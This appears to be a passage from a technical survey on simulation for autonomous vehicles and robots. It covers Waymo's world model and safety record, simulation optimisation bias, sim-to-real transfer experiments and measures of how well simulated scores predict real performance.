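A model trained only on a fleet's recordings has little basis for generating a tornado. Waymo (2026) started instead from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very wide variety of videos. The NeurIPS keynote summary *Genie 3* describes interactive scenes that run at 24 frames a second, stay consistent for minutes and change in response to typed instructions.

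Waymo trained Genie 3 further so that it produces both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The model learned what a tornado looks like from general videos, and it learned how a scene appears in Waymo's sensor data from the additional training. Engineers can control the resulting Waymo World Model in three ways. They can change the car's route, to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of giving way. They can move road users, lanes and traffic lights. They can also type a description, such as a different time of day or light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded there.

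Waymo published demonstrations but no measurements of whether cars drive better after training in these scenes. There may be no real lidar recording of a tornado or an elephant to compare with the generated one. A video of a snowy road also does not contain the friction coefficient between the tyres and the road. If engineers add snow to the images but leave the vehicle model with the grip of dry asphalt, the policy will learn to recognise snow but brake too late on it.

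Simulating a hazard also does not guarantee that the fleet will handle it. Waymo's simulation demonstrations in February included a flooded suburban street. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo recalled about 3,800 vehicles because some had driven into flooded roads, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether the company had used simulated floods in training by then.

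### The record on city streets

Waymo has by far the best-documented operating record. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This amounts to about 841 crashes avoided. The rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower.

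An independent study by IIHS, a US road-safety institute, found broadly similar results. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) excluded incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, it found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. The results were less consistent from city to city.

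| City | Injury crashes (Waymo, to June 2026) | Police-reportable crashes (IIHS, 2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The columns count different crashes in different years, and Waymo had driven little in Austin by 2024. Speed may explain part of Waymo's advantage. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

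Individual crash reports also reflect well on Waymo. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist's article in Understanding AI, covers the reports on 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymos' own mistakes were nearly always overcautious ones, such as stopping in the wrong place.

This is strong evidence that a learned driving system can work on real vehicles at scale, but much weaker evidence for any one of the four views, because Waymo also practises over billions of simulated miles and nobody has run the same cars without the fleet data. Calculating G would require the same software's crash rate in simulation, which the comparison with human drivers doesn't provide. Comparing Waymo with companies that use other methods might help, but IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

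### The freeway pause

On 5 November 2026, a little over four months after the June update, three Waymo cars drove into another freeway construction zone in California. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo said the construction-zone entries caused no collisions or injuries. On 20 November, it announced a recall over closed lanes but was still working on the remedy.

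The pause is consistent with the crash figures, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything is not counted as a crash. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including running red lights and ignoring emergency road closures. Waymo called them largely isolated. Most such events cause no damage, so a fleet's engineers have to search for them.

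As a transfer problem, the episode resembles the small car's test in the unfamiliar room, where only the surroundings changed. The cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles, presumably most of them on city streets, and were still not prepared for closed freeway lanes. The loop detected the failures each time, and Waymo changed its procedures after April and its software after May, but cars entered closed lanes again in November. Correcting the recorded cases evidently did not correct everything that people would regard as the same mistake.

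NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* provides a second example, in which a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then passed it before the bus had retracted its stop sign. Waymo found the event through field monitoring and updated the software. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times.

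### Rare events and small fleets

Even a large fleet rarely encounters some events. Waymo reports driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would encounter a one-in-10-million-mile event about 21 times a year, which is enough to learn from, but a one-in-a-billion-mile event only about once every five years. A company with 20 vehicles, each driving 1,000 miles a week as Waymo's roughly do, would wait nearly ten years to encounter even the more common event once.

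Supporters answer that a world model can turn one recording into thousands of practice runs by changing the light, the weather and the other cars. This gets more use out of rare data, but the variations come from the model. If its training data includes only one example of a car stopping for a temporarily obstructed officer, the model has little basis for predicting what other officers do next.

A fleet's recordings also depend on where and how it drives. Waymo's data come from the places it serves, and the cities in its safety analysis get no appreciable snow. A cautious car rarely pushes into a gap, so it seldom records what happens when it does. The lidar part of Waymo's world model is specific to the company's hardware, so a builder with different sensors would need its own recordings. A pause in service makes these gaps worse by cutting off data that engineers need, which is one reason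 to keep testing with people behind the wheel, as Waymo is doing on freeways.

The cost of learning from vehicles in service depends heavily on who owns them. Waymo owns every car in its fleet, whereas comma.ai can learn from cars its customers bought. Simulated practice is far cheaper than either. A single Gigaflow training run costs under $8,000 and covers nearly four times the distance in Waymo's entire driverless record. Fleet learning also puts other people at risk, because a failure that engineers discover in service has already happened on a public road.

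Builders of aircraft and military vehicles seldom have a fleet to collect data from. The X-62A is a single aircraft, and Have Remy's roughly 100 test points are too few to train a world model. But the data can come from vehicles operated by people, as comma.ai's recordings do. An army could fit cameras to the lorries its soldiers already use, and an air force could fit them to its crewed aircraft. Those recordings would still come mostly from peacetime, when nobody is trying to deceive the sensors.

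Operators of small fleets can also learn part of what they need quickly. The developers of Swift and ANYmal corrected their simulators with a few minutes of data or less, compared with comma.ai's 6,700 hours. The difference arises because a machine's motion follows a few regular patterns, while roads and the people on them vary almost endlessly. A builder with one aircraft can therefore measure in an afternoon how it flies, but must get most of the data on its surroundings from simulation or from someone else's recordings.

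## Does a more faithful simulator help, or do models overfit to it?

Developers who take any of the four views train or test in a simulator, and they have to decide how realistic to make it. People who fit a simulator to each vehicle expect every error they remove to improve transfer. DARPA's TIAMAT programme starts from the opposite hypothesis, that a policy trained in a high-fidelity simulator learns details that are true only of that simulator. Experiments on real robots support both hypotheses, so it matters what each experiment varied and what its robot had to do.

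### Why training finds a simulator's errors

Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. A policy can score well because it is good or because errors in the simulator raise its score, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose there are two candidate policies for a van. The gentle one completes 75% of its runs on the road, and the simulator predicts this correctly because gentle driving is easy to simulate. The fast one uses most of the tyres' grip and completes 70%. The simulator's tyre model is equally likely to have too much grip or too little. Too much grip raises the fast policy's simulated completion rate to 80%, and too little lowers it to 60%.

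| Error in the tyre model | Gentle policy, simulated | Fast policy, simulated | Policy chosen | Its score on the road | G (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much grip | 75% | 80% | Fast | 70% | +10 |
| Too little grip | 75% | 60% | Gentle | 75% | 0 |
| Average | 75% | 70% | | 72.5% | +5 |

The simulator is right about each policy on average, but not about the policy that training chooses. That policy has an average simulated score of 77.5%, while the best available policy completes only 75% of its runs on the road. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this difference the simulation optimisation bias:

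b = E[ max_π Ĵ(π) ] − max_π J(π)

- Ĵ(π) is the simulated score of policy π.
- J(π) is its true score.
- E is the average over the errors that the simulator might have.

Here b is 2.5 points. If the simulated scores are right on average, b cannot be negative, because the highest simulated score is always at least as high as the simulated score of the truly best policy, and that policy's simulated score equals its true score on average. The other 2.5 points of the gap arise because training picks the worse policy half the time.

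Comparing more policies in simulation increases the bias in the best score. If two policies both complete 70% of their real runs, and each simulated score is independently 10 points too high or too low with equal probability, the higher score averages 75%. With ten such policies, the highest score averages almost 80%, although the selected policy still completes 70% of its real runs.

Greater fidelity would help in the van example. If the tyre error were worth 4 points instead of 10, the fast policy could never score above 74%, and training would always choose the gentle one. Using more simulators would help too. If training averaged the scores from two simulators with independent errors, it would choose the fast policy only when both had too much grip, which would halve b to 1.25. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks on average as the number of simulators grows. But their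 proof assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it does not cover the case raised as an objection to TIAMAT, in which all the simulators share an error.

They also tested policies on two laboratory rigs, a motorised plate that keeps a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real rigs they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained with randomised parameters mostly transferred. This is good evidence against trusting one set of unmeasured values, but it does not show how well policies trained in a simulator fitted to the rigs would have transferred.

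The fast policy in the example does well only when the simulator is wrong about grip. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace this idea to Sylvain Koos and colleagues, who suggested in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on things the simulator models badly. The next section covers a clear example, indoor robots that learned to slide along simulated walls. If policies overfit this way, adding a bad tyre model could do more harm than leaving it out and keeping to speeds at which tyre behaviour hardly matters.

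### Three robots and two simulators

DARPA's researchers support their overfitting claim by citing an experiment in *Rethinking Sim2Real*. In that paper, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and no map. The robots were the A1 and AlienGo from Unitree and Spot from Boston Dynamics, and the simulators were Habitat and iGibson.

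Every policy chose a forward, sideways and turning speed once a second. With simple motion, the simulator moved the robot where those speeds would take it, unless it would hit something. With full physics, a controller converted the speeds into joint torques 240 times a second, and the simulator computed the forces on the legs and their contacts with the floor. Each policy trained for three days on eight graphics processors. The experimenters repeated each training run three times and tested the policies in 1,100 simulated episodes.

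The policies trained with simple motion did best overall, and usually did best even in tests with full physics, which they had not been trained on. For the A1 in iGibson, they succeeded in 62.1% of those tests, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained with full physics.

The comparison of 62.1% with 24.2% overstates the advantage of simple training. The full-physics tests used a different leg controller from the one used in training, because the better controller was too slow to train with, so even the policies trained with full physics had to cope with a change. In repeat tests with the original controller, simple training still gave better results in every case but one, so the overall result stands. AlienGo in Habitat, for instance, succeeded in 68.9% of these tests after simple training and 45.4% after full-physics training. The exception was the A1 trained with simple motion in iGibson,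 the case that produced the 62.1% figure.

The experimenters then ran three policies of each type on a real Spot in an office lobby. Each policy ran five routes averaging 10 m, for a total of 15 runs per type.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on Spot | G (points) | Times within 20 cm of an obstacle, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full physics, Habitat | 60.0% | 40.0% | +20.0 | 41.2 |
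| Full physics, iGibson | 20.0% | 67.7% | −47.7 | 12.9 |
| Simple motion, Habitat | 93.3% | 100% | −6.7 | 3.1 |

The policies trained in the simpler simulator completed all five routes every time. A caption in the paper gives a success rate of 20–60% for the policies trained with full physics, but that range matches their scores in simulation, not those on the robot. The policies from the simpler simulator did clearly better on either set of scores.

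### Overfitting or too little practice

One of the two explanations Truong and colleagues offer is that policies overfit to the simulated physics. A policy trained for the A1 with full physics in Habitat succeeded in 49.8% of full-physics episodes there but only 22.3% in iGibson, even though both simulators use the same physics engine.

The other explanation is that simple motion is much faster to compute, so the policies got more practice. In one comparison, both types of policy trained until they stopped improving. The policies trained with simple motion completed 500 million steps in three days, while those trained with full physics completed 50 million in seven. The simple-motion policies scored 12 points higher in a full-physics test. Truong and colleagues attribute the advantage in simulation to scale.

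The sign of G helps distinguish these explanations. An overfitted policy should score well in its simulator and badly on the robot, whereas a policy with too little practice should do badly in both. The policy trained with full physics in Habitat partly fits the first pattern, but it scored only 60% in simulation. The iGibson policy did far better on Spot than in simulation, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Too little practice probably accounts for much of the difference, although each gap is based on only 15 real runs.

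The simple simulators still used detailed 3D scans of more than 1,000 real interiors, so the experiment reduced the fidelity of the motion but not of the surroundings. This distinction matters because the 2021 review of randomised simulations cites an experiment in which the quality of the simulated images correlated strongly with transfer in camera-based tasks.

Truong and colleagues also fitted their simple simulator to the real robot, but at the level of speeds rather than joint forces. They commanded the real Spot to move at random speeds, recorded 6,000 differences between the commanded and actual speeds, and added errors of that size to the simulator. Success stayed at 100%, and a measure of how direct the robot's paths were rose from about 83 to 89 out of 100.

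### When motion is the difficult part

The manufacturer's controller kept Spot upright, and the learned policy could command at most half a metre per second. The nearest equivalent for road vehicles is a policy that chooses a path through a car park and leaves the steering to a separate controller. A racing policy cannot rely on such a controller, because its task is to use the tyres' grip well. Truong and colleagues accept this limit and say that high-fidelity simulators are essential for learning tasks such as walking control.

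*MILER* (2026), a paper on off-road driving, observes that developers often neglect differences in vehicle dynamics when a vehicle moves gently, but that these differences can make it unstable at higher speeds.

The most direct hardware evidence that fidelity helps comes from an underwater vehicle. *CORL-AUV* (2026) compares policies trained with domain randomisation on several models of the vehicle's motion. The most detailed model came from computational fluid dynamics, which calculates how water flows round the hull. In field tests, policies trained on this model transferred more consistently than the others. When the experimenters changed the vehicle's load by 0.907 kg, the simulations predicted success both for the policy trained on the detailed model and for one trained on a simpler model fitted by system identification. Only the first succeeded on the real vehicle, so randomisation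 had not made up for the physics missing from the simpler model.

Loose ground gave a different result. *Sim2Dust* (2025) describes four ways of training a wheeled robot to follow waypoints across grainy soil, with tests on real hardware. Randomising the physics, sensor noise and delays was an important first step, and training on constantly changing computer-generated terrain produced the most broadly effective policy. Simulating the soil as particles could make the policy more robust to some effects, but it required much more computation and may have made the policy generalise less well. *Sim2Dust* also suggests that the particle model may still miss some of what happens between wheel and soil at high speed. The most detailed simulator was therefore not necessarily accurate about the forces that mattered, while the varied terrain gave the robot practice at the skill it needed.

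Experiments with cars suggest that a more faithful simulator helps when the tyres slide. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports that a car overshot its target because the simulator modelled drifting inaccurately. After 20 trials of further training, the car reached the target faster and more precisely. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) calls accurate dynamics models essential, and finds that more randomisation makes a racing policy more robust but eventually limits its performance. The racing drone Swift also depended on a simulator corrected with flight data.

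If realism hurts mainly by slowing training down, a fast copy of a realistic simulator should avoid most of the harm. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) describes such a copy, in which a network learned how cars move in BeamNG, a detailed simulator, and then supplied that motion to GPUDrive, a much faster one. Back in BeamNG, on a virtual copy of a real race circuit, all the policies finished the lap, but the one trained with the network followed its path most closely. When patches of ice were added, policies that had trained on ice got further before spinning, and the best covered 83.4% of the track. These results show that a fast simulator can preserve useful detail from a slow one. The tests were entirely simulated, so they don't show whether BeamNG's ice behaves like real ice.

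### The simulator that had never recorded a fall

A simulator can reproduce recordings accurately and still be wrong about situations the recordings leave out. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a world model that predicts a robot's movements instead of camera images. The robot was the ANYmal D, a later version of the one Hwangbo and colleagues used.

Singh rebuilt the learned simulator from its developers' published code and trained it on the 200 seconds of simulated walking data they had released. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on held-out recordings. Singh then trained a policy in each of three of them and tested the policies in a separate physics simulation. Each policy fell in all 80 of its test episodes, whereas a policy trained in the developers' released simulator fell in 10%.

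The simulated scores gave the opposite ranking. The three failing policies earned 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 points in their own simulators, while the policy from the released simulator earned 2.07. This is an extreme case of the pattern expected from the optimisation bias. The recording contained no falls, so the simulators had no examples of falling to learn from, and at most 0.2% of the episodes they generated ended in a fall. Training could therefore find movements that would topple a real robot but earned high scores in the simulator. The resulting policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the developers' walking policy did.

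Singh next trained simulators on 6 million steps of much broader data, including random movement and the behaviour of earlier, mostly poor policies. The policies trained in these simulators still did not walk, so the lack of falls in the earlier data cannot be the whole explanation. In one simulator, the penalty for entering uncertain situations outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately. Singh traced part of the problem to scaling the data incorrectly and training the simulators too briefly.

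More accurate prediction did not fix the problem either. Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each further on data from the test physics. All 18 became more accurate up to eight steps ahead, or 0.16 seconds, but the policies trained in 13 of them failed. Choosing a simulator by its short-range accuracy would have selected one whose policies failed.

A different check worked better. Singh took a policy already known to walk, ran it in each simulator, and measured how well it followed commands. This ranked the original simulator and its 18 copies in nearly the same order as the policies later trained in them, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the check may only have measured how much each copy differed from the original. A team building its first simulator may also have no trusted policy to run.

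The audit covered one robot with one gait on flat ground, and its final tests used a physics model that Singh built by hand, not a real robot, so it is weak evidence about how often learned simulators fail. It is much stronger evidence that prediction error on good recordings is a poor measure of fidelity for training. For a car, the data missing from such recordings would be skids and near-collisions. The racing cars showed a milder version of the problem, as the tyre model with the lowest yaw-rate error was the one that could not get the car round the track.

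### A simulated car that barely leans

A hand-built simulator can also be accurate for one quantity and badly wrong for another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) compared two J-turns by an instrumented Mini Cooper S with simulated ones in CARLA. In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives away forwards.

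| Quantity | Real car, two runs | Simulation, average of accepted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° and 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak yaw rate | 40.0 and 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 1.55 and 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° and 1.94° | 0.25° |

The simulator got the geometry of the manoeuvre right, including a peak sideslip of about 85 degrees, compared with 87.6 degrees on the real car. But its peak lateral acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, and its peak roll was about a tenth of the real car's.

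Speed explains some of this. The simulated cars were going roughly twice as fast, and on the same path lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed, which would account for a factor of about four. Speed cannot explain the rest, because tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can provide at most about 8.8 m/s², half the simulated acceleration. It also cannot explain why the simulated cars leaned less, since a car that corners harder should lean more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

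The simulator's heading is accurate, so a policy trained in it to turn the car round could transfer well. But a policy trained to avoid rolling over would learn that the car hardly leans however it drives, and might do something dangerous on a real road. Two real runs are too few to measure these ratios precisely, but the combination of too much acceleration and too little roll is physically inconsistent, so more runs would not show the simulator to be right.

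The same work contains a case of overfitting within a single simulator. The J-turn policy, which chooses a sequence of commands and when to switch between them, had a reported success rate of 90.11% under the conditions its developers used. In 1,152 simulated trials with other weather, starting states and switching points, it succeeded in 18.7%, or 16.9% when the car also had to be stable at the end. Not all of this drop reflects overfitting, because the trials changed the policy's own switching points. But the policy had also come to depend on a starting condition that its developers never varied. It failed in every trial that began half a second after the simulator had placed the car, probably because the suspension was still settling.

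### Comparing the remedies directly

Few experiments compare identification, learned corrections and randomisation on the same task. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, come close with a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, that imitates athletic human movements. They trained policies in one simulator, with basic domain randomisation, and used a second simulator as a stand-in for reality. They then corrected the first simulator in one of three ways and continued training:

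- System identification adjusted the robot's mass, centre of mass and motor gains.
- A residual model corrected the simulator's output.
- ASAP, their own method, added a learned correction to each command before the simulator processed it. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, it reduces the commands to match.

The table gives position errors when the Genesis simulator was the stand-in. The replay column measures how far the corrected simulator drifted from a recorded movement after one second. The last column measures how far the robot strayed from the hardest intended movements when the retrained policy controlled it.

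| Correction | Replay error | Error of the retrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 mm | 175 mm |
| System identification | 76.5 mm | 186 mm |
| Residual model | 50.2 mm | 190 mm |
| ASAP | 36.9 mm | 129 mm |

All three corrections helped the simulator reproduce recordings more accurately, but only ASAP clearly improved the policy. The residual model cut replay error by more than a third but did not improve the policy, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting, with small errors growing over time. When another simulator, IsaacSim, served as the stand-in, the residual model reduced the policy's position error on the hardest movements from 148 to 137 mm, but the robot completed only two thirds of those movements, compared with all of them without any correction.

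The comparison is a little hard on system identification, which only searched a coarse grid of parameter values.

On the real humanoid, Gao and colleagues compared ASAP only with the uncorrected policy, so the ranking of the three methods comes from simulators alone. ASAP reduced the position error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a movement that was not in the correction's training data. A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recorded movements, but the motors overheated and two robots broke during data collection, so the experimenters corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings.

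### An experiment that would decide it for cars

None of these experiments varies fidelity and practice separately on a road vehicle. Doing so would take one instrumented car and two simulators. The simple simulator would be a bicycle model with the car's measured wheelbase and understeer coefficient. The detailed one would add a fitted tyre model, suspension and weight transfer. Both would use the same surroundings and vary their parameters by the same proportions.

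Developers would train policies in each simulator for the same number of practice steps, and again for ten times as many. The longer training in the detailed simulator would take a lot of computation, but a distilled copy like the one made from BeamNG might make it practical. On a test track, each of the four kinds of policy would then drive a slow route between parked cars and make an emergency swerve at 70 km/h on a wet surface. Reliably detecting a difference between 90% and 70% success would take about 60 runs per kind on each test, or 480 in all, spread over several independently trained policies of each kind.

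If the detailed simulator causes overfitting, its policies should score higher in simulation but lower on the car than policies given equal practice in a simple simulator. If lack of practice was the problem in Truong and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of simple training should disappear once practice is equal. If fidelity matters most when motion is the difficult part, the detailed simulator should produce better policies for the swerve, even if it makes no difference among the parked cars. The evidence so far makes this last result the most likely, because simple training helped most clearly on a robot walking at half a metre per second with a good low-level controller, and detailed physics helped most clearly on a vehicle that had to manage the forces of the water itself.

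## Do simulated scores predict performance on the vehicle?

Developers need accurate simulated scores to decide whether a model is good enough to release, but to choose between models they only need the scores to rank them correctly. A simulator can be reliable for one purpose and misleading for the other. If it adds 20 points to every model's success rate, the best model will still score highest, but a model that scores 90% in simulation will succeed only 70% of the time on the road.

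### Correlation, reversals and rank violations

Predictivity is how well differences between models in simulation match the differences between them in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed measuring it with a sim-vs-real correlation coefficient:

SRCC = Σ (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √[ Σ (s_i − s̄)² × Σ (r_i − r̄)² ]

- s_i and r_i are the scores of model i in simulation and in reality.
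- s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the models.

This is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the models lie on a rising straight line when real scores are plotted against simulated ones, and near 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

A rank reversal is a pair of models that simulation and reality put in opposite orders. Counting reversals treats a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a swap between the best and the worst. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of the mistake into account:

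MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j ( |r_i − r_j| × v_ij )

Here n is the number of models, and v_ij is 1 if models i and j are reversed and 0 otherwise. For each model, the formula takes the largest real difference among its reversed pairs, then averages these differences over all models.

| Model | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 85% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 40% |

In this invented example, the correlation is 0.96, one of the three pairs is reversed, and the MMRV is (5 + 5 + 0) / 3, or 3.3 points. Although all three figures look good, a developer who relied on the simulated scores would release A when B is better, and would expect 90% from a model that achieves 70%. None of the measures detects the second mistake, because they don't account for an error that raises every score.

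### Robots that slid along simulated walls

Kadian and colleagues trained nine navigation models in Habitat, one of the simulators used in the later experiment with Spot. The models differed in their inputs (a colour camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from colour images) and in their training settings. The robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, had to stop within 20 cm of a given point.

The experimenters arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 m room in three different layouts and made a 3D scan of each. Every model attempted each of five routes three times per layout, both on the robot and in the scanned copy. This came to 810 runs, and the 405 on the real robot took about 40 hours.

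The initial simulator settings were close to those of a public competition held in 2019. In simulation, all the models but one succeeded nearly every time, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. The correlation was 0.60 for a score that also rewards short paths, but on that score 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order in simulation and in reality.

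One cause was that when a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, Habitat let it slide along the wall instead of stopping. Many game engines do the same because it makes movement smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide round a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall. The models had learned to drive into obstacles and slide round them, which the real robot could not do because it stopped when its bumper touched anything.

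Kadian and colleagues then tested the same models with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. They did not retrain any model or repeat any real run. Predictions were best with no sliding and no random error. With those settings, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of reversals fell to five. The table gives path scores, out of 1, for three of the models.

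| Model | Competition settings | Changed simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Estimated depth, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

These models were indistinguishable under the competition settings. The changed simulator identifies the best one, although it underestimates the third.

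The correlation of 0.844 is probably slightly too high, because the experimenters chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models they report it for. This is a small case of the optimisation bias described in the previous section. With only nine models, the estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.97. But the improvement is unlikely to be luck, because the sliding explains the failure so well.

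Making the simulation more realistic did not always improve its predictions. Including the random errors made the predictions worse, even though the errors came from measurements of the same type of robot. But deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned room reduced the correlation by 23%.

### Recent results from robot arms

Most of the recent tests of whether simulated scores predict real ones use robot arms, because an arm on a table can repeat a task cheaply. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared five policies on a low-cost arm and in its digital twin. None had been trained on real data from that setup. Four were networks that turn images and an instruction into movements. The fifth was a language model that wrote code to control the arm and left the grasping to one of those networks. Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts of household objects on the real arm and in simulation.

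| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | G (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | +20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | +13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | +31 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | +31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | +9 |

The simulated and real rankings of the five policies are identical, so the MMRV is zero, and the correlation between the scores is 0.90. A random ordering would match the real one 1 time in 120. But a single real run decided the order of the last two policies, and Hickok's 95% interval for the MMRV extends to 0.169.

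The gaps between policies' scores in simulation did not match the gaps on the arm. π0.5 led MolmoAct2 by 24 points in simulation but by 2 on the arm. Galaxea 0.5 led GR00T N1.7 by 11 points in simulation but by 29 on the arm. In both cases, the simulated gap would have misled a developer deciding whether the better policy was worth its extra cost.

Hickok traces part of the overestimate to the plastic bin, which was much lighter and easier to knock over in reality than in simulation. Hickok also recommends treating simulated success rates as an upper limit on real ones. That limit held for these five policies, but not for the small car's camera-based network, which did better in reality than in simulation on the hard course.

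Other groups report similar correlations. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes automatically from videos and found an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks and five types of policy. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.84, measured after engineers had adjusted the simulated arms until they moved within millimetres of the real ones.

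In each case, the simulator's developers also tested it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators and found weaker results. It tested five policies on nine tasks, with 1,115 real runs, changing the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object. It compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on their order.

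| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |

The SIMPLER paper had introduced the MMRV and shown that its simulator could rank real policies, so a simulator that predicts real performance well for one set of policies and tasks may not do so for another. How well it predicts can also depend on what changes in the test. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the appearance changed.

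Briefly training the policies on REALM's data raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Without that training, a policy could score badly just because the simulated images were unfamiliar. But too much of this training can make policies memorise movements, which hides how well they generalise.

### Paired runs on cars

There is less evidence from full-size vehicles. *Sim2Real-AD* tested two policies on a Ford van, and the one with the better simulated score also did better on the road. With only two policies, however, the rankings would match by chance half the time.

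*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a more systematic test, in which experimenters searched for dangerous situations in simulation and then staged them on a track with a real self-driving car. In eight track runs of two tests that the car had failed in simulation, it broke the safety requirement five times, including once when it hit the pedestrian target. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) adds that 93.3% of the scenarios that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but it wrongly describes all five failures as collisions.

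The simulator was useful for finding failures, but it predicted distances much less accurately. In one test, the car's smallest distance was 1.94 m in reality and 5.85 m in simulation. In another, the smallest distance ranged from 3 to 14 m across real runs, which is too much variation for any simulator to predict a single run closely.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used more pairs of real and simulated drives. It reconstructed 138 real drives through intersections and 75 along curved roads in a simulator built from the car's recordings. The real and simulated values had correlations above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre.

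This correlation compares scenes for one policy, whereas the SRCC compares policies. If another car came close during a recorded drive, it will usually come close in the reconstruction too, even if the simulator would be wrong about a policy that drove differently. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the simulator reproduces recorded drives, but much weaker evidence that it can predict which of two new software versions will perform better on the vehicle.

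Safety measures may also be harder to predict than ordinary ones. Luo and colleagues compared replays of recorded traffic with simulations in which other cars react. The correlation between the two was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections.

Some developers skip the simulator and judge a policy by how closely it predicts recorded human driving. In comma.ai's lane tests, this measure ranked the wrong policy first. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes weighting the prediction errors by the model's uncertainty. In real-world tests, the weighted measure tracked success rates better than the alternatives and was second best at tracking the overall driving score.

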